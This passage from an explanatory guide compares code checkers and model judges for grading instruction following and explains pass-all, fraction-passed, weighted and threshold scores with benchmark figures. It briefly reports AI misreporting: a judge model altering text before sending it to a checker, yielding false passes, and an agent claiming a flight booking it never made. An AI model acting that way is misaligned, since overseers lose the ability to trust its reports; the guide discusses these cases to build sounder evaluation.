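2. The second asks whether simple rules about the words can settle each constraint. Word counts and required keywords go to code, and tone, genre and structure go to a judge. The model discards anything meaningless, such as "NA".
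3. The third asks for a short Python function that returns true or false for each constraint assigned to code.

Either code or a judge can check some constraints. For example, the second prompt has the judge check which language a response is in, while IFEval checks this with code.

In an earlier step, while building the main training set, the researchers read the model-written checkers and found almost no errors. But one of the worked examples in the third prompt has a mistake. It checks whether the word "huge" appears three times by counting those four letters wherever they occur, so it also counts "hugely". A model that imitates the example will make the same mistake with other words.

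RewardAgent, the system in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, adds a repair step. If a checker crashes, the system returns the code and error message to the model, which tries again. This catches code that crashes, but not code that runs and tests the wrong thing. On the 444 pairs, RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini chose correctly 75.5% of the time. When Peng and colleagues replaced its checkers with a direct mark from the same model, accuracy fell to 60.4%. Both versions also add a general quality score, so neither figure measures the checkers alone.

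### Neuro-symbolic verification

"Neuro-symbolic" describes systems that combine neural networks, such as language models, with formal logic. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) present one called NSVIF in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*. Applied to the letter to Ms Okafor, it would work as follows:

1. A language model lists the constraints and writes a formula for how they combine. Here the formula is *words* AND *bullets* AND *date* AND *polite* AND *faithful*.
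2. The model labels each constraint as logic or semantic, which correspond roughly to code-checkable and judgment constraints.
3. For each logic constraint, it plans and writes a Python checker. If the checker crashes, the model gets three attempts to fix it by default, and then a judge takes over.
4. For each semantic constraint, it writes a short prompt for a judge.
5. A program called Z3, which solves logical formulas, combines the verdicts. The first four are true and the fifth is false, so the letter fails, and the output names the constraint responsible.

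The formula matters more when a request contains alternatives. If the letting agent also wanted "a phone number or an email address", the model would add (*phone* OR *email*), and a letter with either would satisfy that part of the formula.

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 texts, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 broke at least one constraint. The following results all use GPT-4.1:

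| Method | False passes | False fails | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole text | 347 | 2 | 57.4% |
| Separate constraints and a formula, with a judge for all of them | 81 | 49 | 84.1% |
| The same, with code for logic constraints | 23 | 18 | 95.0% |

Separating the constraints and combining them with a formula accounts for about 27 points of the improvement, and checking with code accounts for another 11. The benchmark favours this method because code can check eight of its ten types of constraint. The other two are topic and tone, which the researchers chose because they are among the least subjective.

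In all 23 false passes, GPT-4.1 changed the text while sending it to the checker, and the checker correctly found that the changed version met the constraint. The same thing can happen when a judge calls a code tool, such as a word counter, during grading. It is safer for the surrounding program to send the letter to the tool directly, or to count the words first and put the total in the judge's prompt.

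Some constraints need both code and a judge. If the limit of 150 to 200 words applied only to the part of the letter about the repair, a program couldn't easily tell where that part began. A judge could copy that part out, and code could then confirm that the passage occurs in the letter and count its words.

### Where routing fails

Routing goes wrong when the checker tests something easier than the real requirement. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, NSVIF put at least one constraint in the wrong class in 508 of the 820 cases. It often classified a text's topic as a logic constraint and wrote code to check it, such as a search for the word "education". That search can reject an essay about schools that never uses the word or accept an essay on another topic that happens to include it.

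Su and colleagues conclude that NSVIF did worse than a plain judge here, based on F1 scores of 37.3% for NSVIF and 66.6% for the judge. But NSVIF's verdicts were correct more often, 60.4% of the time against 54.1%. F1 in this test measures how well a grader recognises texts that follow their instructions, and a grader that passed everything would score about 64.6%. Bad routing made NSVIF far too strict, whereas the judge alone was far too lenient. The published rates imply around 28 false passes and 295 false fails for NSVIF, compared with around 360 and 16 for the judge.

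A program could test whether a letter is polite by searching for "please" or "thank you", but it would fail a courteous letter that used neither and pass one that said "Thank you for finally returning our call." Before relying on a checker, an evaluator can try to write one response that passes it but breaks the requirement, and another that fails it but meets the requirement. Neither should be possible with a good word counter, but writing both for the politeness search takes about a minute.

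Anthropic warns of a similar problem with agents, where developers often want to check that certain tools were called in a certain order. Agents regularly find valid routes that nobody expected, so Anthropic usually prefers to grade the result. In its flight-booking example, the grader looks for the reservation in the database, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when it hasn't.

Code checkers can also be stricter than the task requires. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of AI agents, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after corrections, but strict number matching explains only part of the rise. The corrections also dealt with ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and the agent ran in a less restrictive set-up.

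A router can also make the opposite mistake and send a countable constraint to a judge. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. This error is harder to notice because the judge's verdict comes with a plausible reason.

Peng and colleagues measured how much routing errors reduced accuracy by choosing the appropriate check themselves. With GPT-4o mini as the router, this raised accuracy by only 2 to 4 points on three benchmarks. With the smaller Llama 3 8B, it raised accuracy from 52.9% to 73.1% on JudgeBench, a set of knowledge questions.

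### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

Faithfulness and factual accuracy sound like similar constraints, but the grader needs the notes to judge faithfulness and a reliable source about the world to judge factual accuracy. The sentence about lower gas bills may well be true, since new boilers are often more efficient, but it breaks the fifth constraint because the notes don't contain it.

RewardAgent's fact check compares two responses. A language model finds where their claims differ, writes questions that would settle the difference, collects evidence and scores both. Checking only the differences avoids many searches. On JudgeBench, this procedure scored 68.2% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 52.9% when the model scored each response directly.

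Access to a search engine lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results interfered. With Llama 3 8B, search raised accuracy slightly, perhaps because the smaller model had less built-in knowledge. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) lets the judge decide whether to search for evidence when a response makes a technical claim, such as how a standard library function behaves. An evaluator who adds search should therefore test the judge with and without it.

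Code can check a fact that has a single known answer and few ways to write it, such as a company's revenue for a given quarter. It can also confirm that every date and price in a letter appears in the notes. This second check would miss the sentence about gas bills because it contains no numbers.

### Cost, repeatability and debugging

Code is the more practical choice when it would be about as accurate as a judge. Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug, but they can fail valid responses that take an unexpected form. Model judges can handle open-ended responses, but they cost more, vary between runs and need checking against human grades. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, a model where necessary, and people sparingly, to validate the other graders.

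*VerIF* reports how much compute a model judge used during training. With QwQ-32B as the judge, scoring a batch of 512 responses took about 180 seconds on eight H800 graphics processors, or about 2.8 processor-seconds per response. This was roughly 80% of the time for each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts took 120 seconds on one processor, or about 0.23 processor-seconds per response. A word counter uses almost no compute by comparison.

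Writing the checker can still be expensive. If it costs *W* to write and test, and a judge costs *J* per response, code becomes cheaper after about *W*/*J* responses. A word counter that takes the limits as settings can serve thousands of prompts, but a checker for an unusual constraint in a single letter may never recover its cost. NSVIF also makes several model calls before it runs any code.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) lists scale and reproducibility as benefits of programmatic checks. Model-written checkers are reproducible only if the evaluator saves them. A system that writes new code each time can give the same response different verdicts, just as a model judge can.

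A programmer can correct the faulty line in a code checker and retest it on stored responses. A judge's prompt is harder to fix, because a new sentence may change verdicts on other constraints. With either grader, it helps to record which constraint failed and how. Su and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nine instructions that it had failed to follow. It corrected all nine in fewer than five attempts when told which constraint it had broken and how. When told only that the response had failed, it still had not corrected three of them after 15 attempts. This is a small sample, but a developer looking for a fault in a product needs the same information.

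### Which grader for which type of constraint

The *VerIF* percentages in this table are shares of pairs, probably with ties counted as wrong. They are therefore useful for comparing graders but aren't rates of correct verdicts.

| Type of constraint | Grader to prefer | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Code | 53% for code and 29% for a judge in *VerIF*; GPT-4.1 estimated word counts in tests by Su and colleagues | The code's definition of a word or sentence differs from the user's |
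| Keywords | Code | 76% and 36% in *VerIF* | The code matches part of a longer word, or demands exact wording when the user wanted only the meaning |
| Format | Code for bullets, JSON and other fixed forms; a judge for overall structure | 39% and 29% in *VerIF*; newer judges do comparatively well on format, according to Wen and colleagues | The code rejects a valid variant |
| Required content | A judge, or code if the user asked for an exact phrase | 31% for a judge and 8% for code in *VerIF*, so both were weak | The judge accepts a partial mention, or code searches for a keyword in place of the idea |
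| Faithfulness to a source | A judge that has the source in its prompt, with code to compare names and numbers | Indirect: Lin's judges graded more consistently when they had an official answer | A plausible addition passes |
| Factual accuracy | A judge with a reference answer or tested search; code for a single known answer | A separate fact check beat a direct mark by 15 points on JudgeBench in tests by Peng and colleagues, but search lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy | The judge relies on outdated knowledge or irrelevant search results |
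| Style | A judge, with a sample of its verdicts checked by people | 73% for a judge and 18% for code in *VerIF*, but Wen and colleagues found style among the types where judges fall furthest behind people | The judge's standard differs from the users' |

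## Pass-all and fraction-passed scores: what each measures

Once every constraint has a verdict, the evaluator must combine the verdicts into a score. The letter to Ms Okafor scored 0 under pass-all and 0.8 under fraction-passed. Over hundreds of responses, the two scores can differ almost as widely, and they can rank the same models differently.

### Formulas and published names

Suppose there are *m* responses and response *i* has *n*ᵢ constraints. Let *v*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the grader marked constraint *j* of response *i* as met, and 0 otherwise. Then

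Pass-all = (1/*m*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ

Fraction-passed, pooled = Σᵢ Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *n*ᵢ

Fraction-passed, averaged = (1/*m*) Σᵢ [(1/*n*ᵢ) Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ]

The product Πⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 only if every verdict on the response is 1, so a single failure makes it 0.

Nearly every benchmark has its own names for these scores.

| Benchmark | Source | Pass-all | Fraction-passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Zhou and colleagues | prompt-level accuracy | instruction-level accuracy (pooled) |
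| FollowBench | Jiang and colleagues | hard satisfaction rate | soft satisfaction rate (pooled and averaged are the same at each level) |
| InFoBench | Qin and colleagues | – | decomposed requirements following ratio (pooled) |
| AdvancedIF | *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* | overall pass rate | micro rubric pass rate (pooled) |
| GDP.xlsx | Garre and colleagues | strict pass@1 | reward (for one attempt) |

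IFEval and GDP.xlsx use "strict" differently. In IFEval, it means that the code checks the response without cleaning it first, so both the pass-all and fraction-passed scores have a strict version. In GDP.xlsx, it means that the response has to meet every criterion.

In IFEval's first results, from 2023, GPT-4 had a pass-all score of 76.9% and a fraction-passed score of 83.6% under strict checking. PaLM 2 S, a smaller model from Google, had 43.1% and 55.8%. The two scores are fairly close because the prompts started with only one to three constraints each, and the scores are identical when a prompt has one constraint.

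### Pooling and averaging

Suppose one response meets 5 of 10 constraints and another meets 2 of 2. Pooling the constraints gives a score of 7 out of 12, or 0.58. Averaging the two responses' scores, 0.5 and 1, gives 0.75. The results differ because pooling gives the first response five times the weight of the second, while averaging weights them equally.

The pooled score minus the averaged score equals the covariance between the number of constraints in a request and the fraction met, divided by the mean number of constraints per request. Models commonly do worse on requests with more constraints, which makes the covariance negative and the pooled score lower than the averaged score.

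InFoBench's harder set contains 248 of the 500 instructions but 1,560 of the 2,250 questions, so it carries about half the weight in a score averaged over instructions and 69% in one pooled over questions. A model that passed 90% of the questions for every easy instruction and 70% for every hard one would score 80% averaged and 76% pooled. Qin and colleagues pool the questions for their main score, but they used a fraction per instruction for the comparison with the experts' overall marks, because each expert had given one mark per response.

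FollowBench starts from a simple instruction and adds one constraint at a time, up to five. "Recommend 5 films" becomes a request for Chinese films, then for Chinese films released before 1990. Jiang and colleagues calculate both scores separately for each level. Instructions at the same level have the same number of constraints, so pooling and averaging give the same result. The paper's overall figure, however, is a plain average of the five levels, which is 77.2% for GPT-4. Weighting the levels by their number of constraints, as pooling would, gives 75.6%.

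Both forms of the fraction-passed score are valid. The pooled score estimates the chance that the model meets a constraint picked at random, and the averaged score estimates the share of constraints it meets in a typical request. A difference of a point or two between two published scores may come only from which form each one uses.

### How far pass-all and fraction-passed can part

If every response has the same number of constraints, the pass-all score can't exceed the fraction-passed score. Before averaging, a response that passes every constraint adds 1 to both totals. Any other response adds 0 to the pass-all total and at least 0 to the fraction-passed total.

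A response that fails has missed at least one constraint, so its own fraction is at most 1 − 1/*n*. That gives *f* ≤ *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − 1/*n*), which rearranges to *P* ≥ 1 − *n*(1 − *f*). Together,

max(0, 1 − *n*(1 − *f*)) ≤ *P* ≤ *f*

The pass-all score reaches the top of this range when each failing response misses everything, and the bottom when the failures are spread as thinly as possible, one to a response. If instead each constraint has the same chance *f* of being met, independently of the others, then *P* = *f*ⁿ. With ten constraints the numbers are:

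| Fraction-passed | Lowest possible pass-all | Pass-all if failures are independent | Highest possible pass-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

With a fraction-passed score of 0.90, anywhere from none to nine in ten of the responses could meet every constraint.

When responses have different numbers of constraints, the pass-all score still can't exceed the average of the per-response fractions, but it can exceed the pooled fraction. For example, if one response meets 2 of 2 constraints and another meets 0 of 10, the pass-all score is 0.50 and the pooled fraction is 2/12, or about 0.17.

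A model can meet most of the criteria and still get a low pass-all score when rubrics are long. Gemini 4 Argon's pass-all score on GDP.xlsx is 38.3%, and the rubrics average about 11 criteria. If every rubric had that length and failures were independent, a model could get this score while meeting about 92% of the criteria.

### Do failures occur independently?

The formula *f*ⁿ is convenient but fits real results badly. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking* reports both scores for several small models on AdvancedIF's single-message requests, which average 7.44 criteria. Qwen3-4B met 70.1% of the criteria, and 30.9% of its responses passed all of them. If passing each criterion were independent of passing the others, the pass-all score would be 0.701 to the power 7.44, or about 7%. Qwen3-1.7B met 56.8% of the criteria, and 18.1% of its responses passed all of them, compared with a predicted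 1.5%.

Part of the gap comes from the varying number of criteria. If a response has a 70% chance of meeting each criterion, it passes all of them 24% of the time when there are four and 3% of the time when there are ten. These two rates average 13%, well above the 8% for seven criteria, because going from seven criteria to four raises the rate more than going from seven to ten lowers it.

This can't explain most of the gap. He et al. aimed for at least six instructions in each of these prompts and capped the rubrics at 20 criteria. If every rubric has at least six criteria, the most favourable mix of lengths that averages 7.44 raises the prediction for Qwen3-4B only to about 11%. Differences in difficulty between the constraints of one request lower the prediction, so they don't explain the gap either. A model that meets an easy constraint 90% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time meets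 both 45% of the time, compared with 49% for two constraints at 70%.

The rest of the gap must come from bunching, where many of the failures fall in some responses and others have none. Failures can bunch because some requests are harder throughout, or because a single mistake breaks several constraints. In a GDP.xlsx task about a clinical data dictionary, for example, one criterion requires all eight codes for housebound patients and another requires the correct value for all eight, so an answer that leaves out a code fails both.

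*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday jobs such as planning a trip or comparing products. An output that breaks the required format scores 0 on every part of the task. Among the six cheapest configurations, 7.1% of runs delivered no valid file, compared with 0.3% among four of the strongest.

FollowBench allows a cleaner test of independence because the number of constraints is fixed. On its 30 instructions with five format constraints each, GPT-3.5 met 82.0% of the constraints and passed all five in 50.0% of responses. If it met each constraint independently, it would pass all five in about 37%. With only 30 responses, that difference could be chance, but all 13 models tested by Jiang and colleagues have higher pass-all scores on these instructions than independence predicts, and for most, the gap is at least ten percentage points.

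By contrast, on the 30 instructions with five style constraints, the pass-all scores of five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, are within a point of what they would be if the constraints failed independently. A model that fails to add humour is apparently no more likely to miss the Shakespearean tone as well, at least on this small sample. How much failures cluster depends on the constraints, so an evaluator can't convert one score into the other with a fixed formula.

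FollowBench also has a category in which the two scores are identical at every level. The model has to recognise which of several answer patterns in the prompt applies to its question. The grader tests the finished answer once, so the supposed constraints all pass or fail together. The scores are exactly at the upper bound because of how the test works, so they are not evidence of how the models fail.

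### When the two scores rank models differently

Suppose two models write letters, and each letter has ten constraints. Model A meets all ten constraints in 60% of its letters and five in the rest. Model B misses exactly one constraint in every letter.

| | Pass-all | Fraction-passed | Faults per 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 200 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.90 | 100 |

If the letting agent sends the letters without reading them, model A is better, because 60 of its 100 letters are correct and none of model B's are. If someone reads and corrects every letter, model B leaves half as many faults to fix. If model B always misses the same constraint, such as including the date, the agent can add the date automatically and have 100 correct letters.

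Reversals also occur in published results, though mostly between models with close scores. On FollowBench's instructions with five constraints, LLaMA2-Chat-13B had a higher pass-all score than Vicuna-13B (38.1% to 34.0%) but a lower fraction-passed score (52.2% to 53.6%). On AdvancedIF, Tülu 3 8B met 70.4% of the criteria, slightly more than Qwen3-4B, but met all of them in 27.7% of responses, slightly fewer than Qwen3-4B. The difference in criteria met is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the two models are better described as tied on fraction passed, with Qwen3-4B slightly ahead on pass-all.

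The two scores diverge most clearly between two versions of Tülu. After further training with rewards from code-based checkers, the model's fraction-passed score fell from 70.4% to 65.6%, while its pass-all score went from 27.7% to 28.4%, a change within the noise.

A reader who has both scores can work out how bad the failing responses are. If *f* is the averaged fraction, the failing responses meet on average

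(*f* − *P*) / (1 − *P*)

of their constraints. This gives 0.5 for model A and 0.9 for model B. For GPT-3.5 on the format constraints it gives 0.64, so a failing response missed 1.8 constraints out of five on average. That number is often more useful than either score alone to someone deciding whether to repair failed responses or generate new ones.

### The case for pass-all

Many outputs are useful only if they are entirely right, and the person who receives one often can't see what is wrong with it. In the data-dictionary task in GDP.xlsx, a model has to find the codes in a clinical dataset that identify patients who haven't left home for over four weeks or who have arthritis. GPT-6 Astra listed three of the eight housebound codes, each with the right value, and didn't mention that the first survey form has no field for arthritis.

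The answer failed three of the seven criteria, so its fraction-passed score is 0.57. Everything in the list is true, but a reader couldn't tell from it that five codes are missing. A researcher who used it to select patients would leave out everyone recorded only under those five codes. The pass-all score of 0 therefore reflects the answer's value better than 0.57 does.

In 39 of the 70 tasks, Garre and colleagues' rubrics include one criterion that requires every item of a set and another that forbids any extra item, so that an answer can't pass by listing only the items most likely to be correct or by listing everything that might qualify.

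Pass-all also gives a response no credit for meeting only the easy criteria. By the count in the GDP.xlsx paper, an empty reply would meet about 263 of the 791 criteria, many of which require only that the response avoid a particular error or describe an item correctly if it mentions it. An empty reply would therefore get a fraction-passed score of about 33%, and a score of 50% is only about a quarter of the way from there to a perfect score. Under pass-all, an empty reply would fail every task, because every rubric requires the response to state at least one thing.

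### The case for fraction-passed

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. In its example, a support agent identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund. This agent is better than one that fails at the first step, but a developer who sees a score of 0 for both can't tell that one of them nearly completed the task.

The separate verdicts also show which constraints a model fails, which the overall fraction doesn't. A score of 0.8 might mean that a model misses a fifth of the constraints at random or that it fails every word limit and nothing else. Zhou and colleagues publish instruction-level accuracy for each group of constraints for this reason. Separate verdicts also help expose broken tasks. If every model fails the same criterion, they all get a pass-all score of 0 on that task, and the verdicts show which criterion to examine.

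The third argument is that pass-all scores are not sensitive to progress on hard tasks until the model is already good, which is a floor effect. With ten independent constraints per task, a model that improves from meeting 50% of them to meeting 60% raises its pass-all score from 0.1% to 0.6%. On a test of 70 tasks, both versions would most likely score 0.

Near the top of the scale, the same improvement raises the pass-all score more than the fraction-passed score, but the pass-all score also varies more from one sample of tasks to another. If each response has ten constraints and failures are independent, a rise from 98% to 99% in the fraction-passed score corresponds to a rise from 82% to 90% in the pass-all score, so the fraction-passed gain can look trivial by comparison. The table uses the same assumptions to compare each gain with its standard error, which is roughly how much the score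 would typically change with a new sample of 70 responses.

| Share of constraints met | Gain in fraction-passed | In standard errors | Gain in pass-all | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 50% to 52% | 2 points | 1.1 | 0.05 points | 0.1 |
| from 90% to 92% | 2 points | 1.8 | 8.6 points | 1.5 |
| from 98% to 99% | 1 point | 1.9 | 8.7 points | 1.9 |

The fraction-passed score is far more sensitive to improvement than the pass-all score on hard tasks. The two are about equally sensitive on easy tasks, although the larger gap in pass-all scores can look like stronger evidence. The fraction-passed score loses some of its advantage when failures are concentrated in the same responses, because that makes it vary more between responses.

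Neither score helps measure progress once a model meets nearly every constraint. Anthropic notes that a test on which a model scores 100% can still detect a decline but not an improvement. It suggests keeping such tests to catch declines and writing harder ones to measure progress.

A sensitive score is useful only if partial success is related to full success. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compares a strict test of the final result with rubric scores from model judges, over 770 runs of long biological analyses. The average rubric score was above zero in 94.2% of runs, so developers could use it to compare runs even though most failed the strict test. But its correlation with the pass rate was only 0.36. Only 34.2% of the runs in the top tenth by rubric score passed, and in the middle of the range a higher rubric score didn't reliably go with more passes.

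The strict test and the rubric judge different things, so this doesn't compare pass-all and fraction-passed scores on the same verdicts. Some of the mismatch may also come from judges that gave too much credit. Still, the mismatch is a reason to check that more work eventually gets finished as the fraction passed rises.

### A threshold between the two

Some evaluators choose a pass mark below 100%. In EverydayBench, a judge scores each part of the output from 1 to 5. A task passes if the weighted total is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Huang and colleagues call this the strict pass rate, although it is more lenient than pass-all.

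The pass mark makes a large difference. In the four strong configurations, 57% of the parts fell short of full marks, but 72% of those lost only one point, often because a claim went slightly beyond the web page it cited. If every part had needed full marks, these small faults would have failed a task just as a missing file would. With the pass mark used, the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each passed 54.5% of the tasks.

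A threshold is cruder when criteria are pass-or-fail. With ten equally weighted criteria and an 85% pass mark, a response can fail any one criterion and still pass, whether the failure is a missing bullet point or an invented fact. The threshold works better if the evaluator first decides which criteria a response may fail.

### FollowBench's consecutive levels

Because FollowBench adds constraints one at a time, it can also measure how far a model gets before it first fails. For each starting instruction, Jiang and colleagues count the levels the model passes in a row from the first, then average the counts to get a score called "consistent satisfaction levels". A model that passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 of an instruction but fails level 3 gets a count of 2.

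GPT-4 scored 3.3 out of 5 in 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 2.9, and the best open model scored 2.4. Jiang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 can follow about three added constraints. The averages support this only loosely, because GPT-4 scored 4.3 on style constraints but 1.9 on instructions that mix several types. The limit therefore depends heavily on which constraints are added.

The measure also rests on the assumption that a model that fails one level would fail the harder ones, which is often untrue. After a failure, GPT-4 also failed the later levels only 42.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for ChatGLM3-6B, a much weaker model. A model that fails level 1 gets no credit for any of the five levels, even if it passes the other four, and strong models lose the most credit in this way. The measure is most useful alongside the pass-all score for each level. GPT-4's pass-all score fell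 from 84.7% with one constraint to 61.9% with five, while ChatGLM3-6B's fell from 60.9% to 21.4%.

### Every constraint, or every attempt

Models can give a different response each time, so evaluators often run the same task several times. A model can pass every constraint in one response and still fail on another attempt. If it writes the letter to Ms Okafor five times and four letters meet all five constraints, its pass-all score is 0.8, even though one attempt failed.

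Anthropic describes two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. The two are equal when *k* = 1. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, at least one of three attempts succeeds about 98% of the time, and all three succeed about 42% of the time.

The 42% assumes that every task has the same 75% chance of success, but in practice successes cluster in certain tasks, just as failures cluster in certain responses. In tests by Dong and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had a 92.1% success rate on IFEval. If every prompt had that same chance, ten independent attempts would all succeed on 44% of prompts, but all ten did on 85.6%. Most prompts were nearly certain successes, and a small group accounted for most of the failures.

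GDP.xlsx uses five attempts per task, and its headline score is the average share of attempts that meet every criterion. The leader's 38.3% could mean it always succeeds on 38% of the tasks and never on the others. It could also mean it has a 38.3% chance on each task, in which case it would pass all five attempts less than 1% of the time. An office deciding which jobs to hand over needs per-task results to tell these cases apart.

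The right measure depends on how people will use the output. Pass^*k* suits a customer-service system, where each customer expects it to work. Pass@*k* suits work in which one good result is enough, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. It suits the letter to Ms Okafor less well, because one correct draft in five helps only if someone can tell which one it is.

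## Weights, required criteria and dependencies

Pass-all and fraction-passed scores give every constraint equal weight. A fourth bullet point in the letter to Ms Okafor would lower its score as much as the claim about her gas bills does, although only the claim could mislead her. Many benchmarks therefore give some criteria more points than others, or let one failure cancel the credit for the rest.

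### Weighted sums and negative points

The simplest change is to give each criterion *i* a weight *w*ᵢ. With *v*ᵢ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a response scores

Score = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

When all criteria have equal weight, the weighted score is the fraction passed. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a pancreatic cancer benchmark, rubric writers can give a criterion up to 10 points based on its clinical and informational importance, and can deduct up to 10 points for incorrect or misleading content.

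OpenAI's HealthBench subtracts points too. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, and it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and that a conversation's score is the total for all criteria that apply to the response, including negative ones, divided by the sum of the positive points.

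*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces three of the criteria for grading responses to a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A response earns 9 points for instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 if it doesn't advise seeing a professional when symptoms such as numbness appear or get worse. If these were the only criteria, a response that gave only the instructions on strain and posture would score (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27, and an empty response would score −5/15, or −0.33.

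That negative criterion is an ordinary requirement stated in reverse. If the rubric instead gave 5 points for including the warning, the two scores would be 9/20 and 0, and any set of responses to this question would rank in the same order. But leaving out the warning would lower the score by a quarter of the maximum instead of a third.

Negative points are more useful when they apply to mistakes, such as recommending the wrong dose. An empty reply makes no mistakes, so it neither gains nor loses points. On GDP.xlsx, which instead rewards avoiding errors, an empty reply would meet about a third of the criteria. The drawback of negative points for mistakes is that a "yes" from the judge means the reply did something wrong, and MA-Bench's judge did worst on criteria worded that way.

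A conversation's score can be negative, so the result depends on whether the evaluator cuts off values below zero before or after averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* averages the conversation scores, then limits the average to between 0 and 1. *InclusionMed* (2026) also limits only the final average on HealthBench Professional. The code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead limits each response's score before averaging. If two responses score 0.8 and −0.4, limiting the average gives 0.2, while limiting each score gives 0.4. Because the second method's result is never lower and sometimes higher, scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

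Long answers have more chances to earn points, and HealthBench Professional corrects for this. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

Adjusted score = *s* − *c*(*ℓ* − 2,000)

where *s* is the original score, *ℓ* is the answer's length in characters and *c* is 0.0000294. Every 1,000 characters above 2,000 cost about 2.9 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points.

The same report applies the formula to another version, HealthBench Hard, with a *c* more than twice as large. After the adjustment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.2 and the medical model KMed-31B scores 25.3. Their answers average about 1,700 and 4,100 characters respectively, which implies original scores of roughly 39 and 42. The adjustment therefore reverses the models' order, and a smaller *c* could have left KMed-31B ahead.

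A weighted sum can't guarantee that a response with a serious failure gets a low score. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, a response earns 6 points for passing a safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for a formatting failure. The stated aim is to keep a well-formatted but dangerous response from scoring well. Failing the safety criterion instead of passing it lowers the score by 11 points, but whether that is enough depends on how many points the other 22 criteria are worth.

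Another approach keeps the weights equal and gives the judge more verdicts to choose from. For some of its criteria, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 for a criterion met, 0.5 for one partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. A false statement about a treatment therefore scores lower than saying nothing about it, instead of the same. One response to a set of seven criteria met one, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.7 out of 100. If one of the omissions had been an error, the score would have been 28.6.

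### Weighted sums with a pass mark

Someone who has to accept or reject a piece of work needs a verdict on the whole of it, and may be willing to overlook a small fault. Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, scale the weights of each task to add up to 100 and let the task's author set a pass mark *τ*. The task passes if

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ ≥ *τ*

Each verdict comes from either an exact comparison with a reference answer or a majority vote of several model judges.

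A pass mark *τ* can make a criterion compulsory even if it isn't marked as required. If a criterion's weight is more than 100 − *τ*, a response that fails it can't pass. With a pass mark of 80, this applies to any criterion worth more than 20 points.

In a test with 75 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 49.6 points and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 34.1. Gemini passed 15 of its 46 graded tasks (32.6%), and Claude passed 14 of 63 (22.2%). Gemini's lead is overstated because more of its attempts produced no result that could be graded. If the missing results counted as failures, the pass rates would be 20% and 19%.

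Looram and colleagues also replaced five large judge models with five small ones, which cut the cost of judging by 97%. The two panels disagreed on about one criterion in six, but 70% to 87% of the tasks received exactly the same points with either panel. Some disagreements probably cancelled out in the total, and exact comparisons don't depend on the judges.

An evaluator can also base the threshold on what experts achieve. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, wrote 30 equally weighted criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these answers met 10.2 criteria on average. The team therefore set the threshold at ten. A response that meets *s* criteria earns

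max(0, *s* − 9) / 21

so nine criteria earn nothing, ten earn 1/21 and all 30 earn full marks. This gives more information than a plain pass mark, which doesn't distinguish a response that meets ten criteria from one that meets 30.

The 11 models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria but had threshold scores of 17.8% to 32.9%. Most of this difference comes from the formula, though Zheng and colleagues describe it as a persistent gap in coverage. A model that met 12 of the 30 criteria in every response would have a fraction-passed score of 40% and a threshold score of 14%, even though no response fell below the threshold.

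The threshold also doesn't specify which ten criteria a response must meet, so one could pass by communicating well and still fail every safety criterion. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights ignore how serious an error is, and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### Priority scoring

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CFBench*, deal with this problem by labelling each constraint primary or secondary. Their benchmark has 1,000 Chinese instructions. If a response fails any primary constraint, it scores 0. Otherwise, let *A* be the share of secondary constraints that it meets. The response counts as satisfactory, and scores 1, if

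0.5 + 0.5*A* > 0.8

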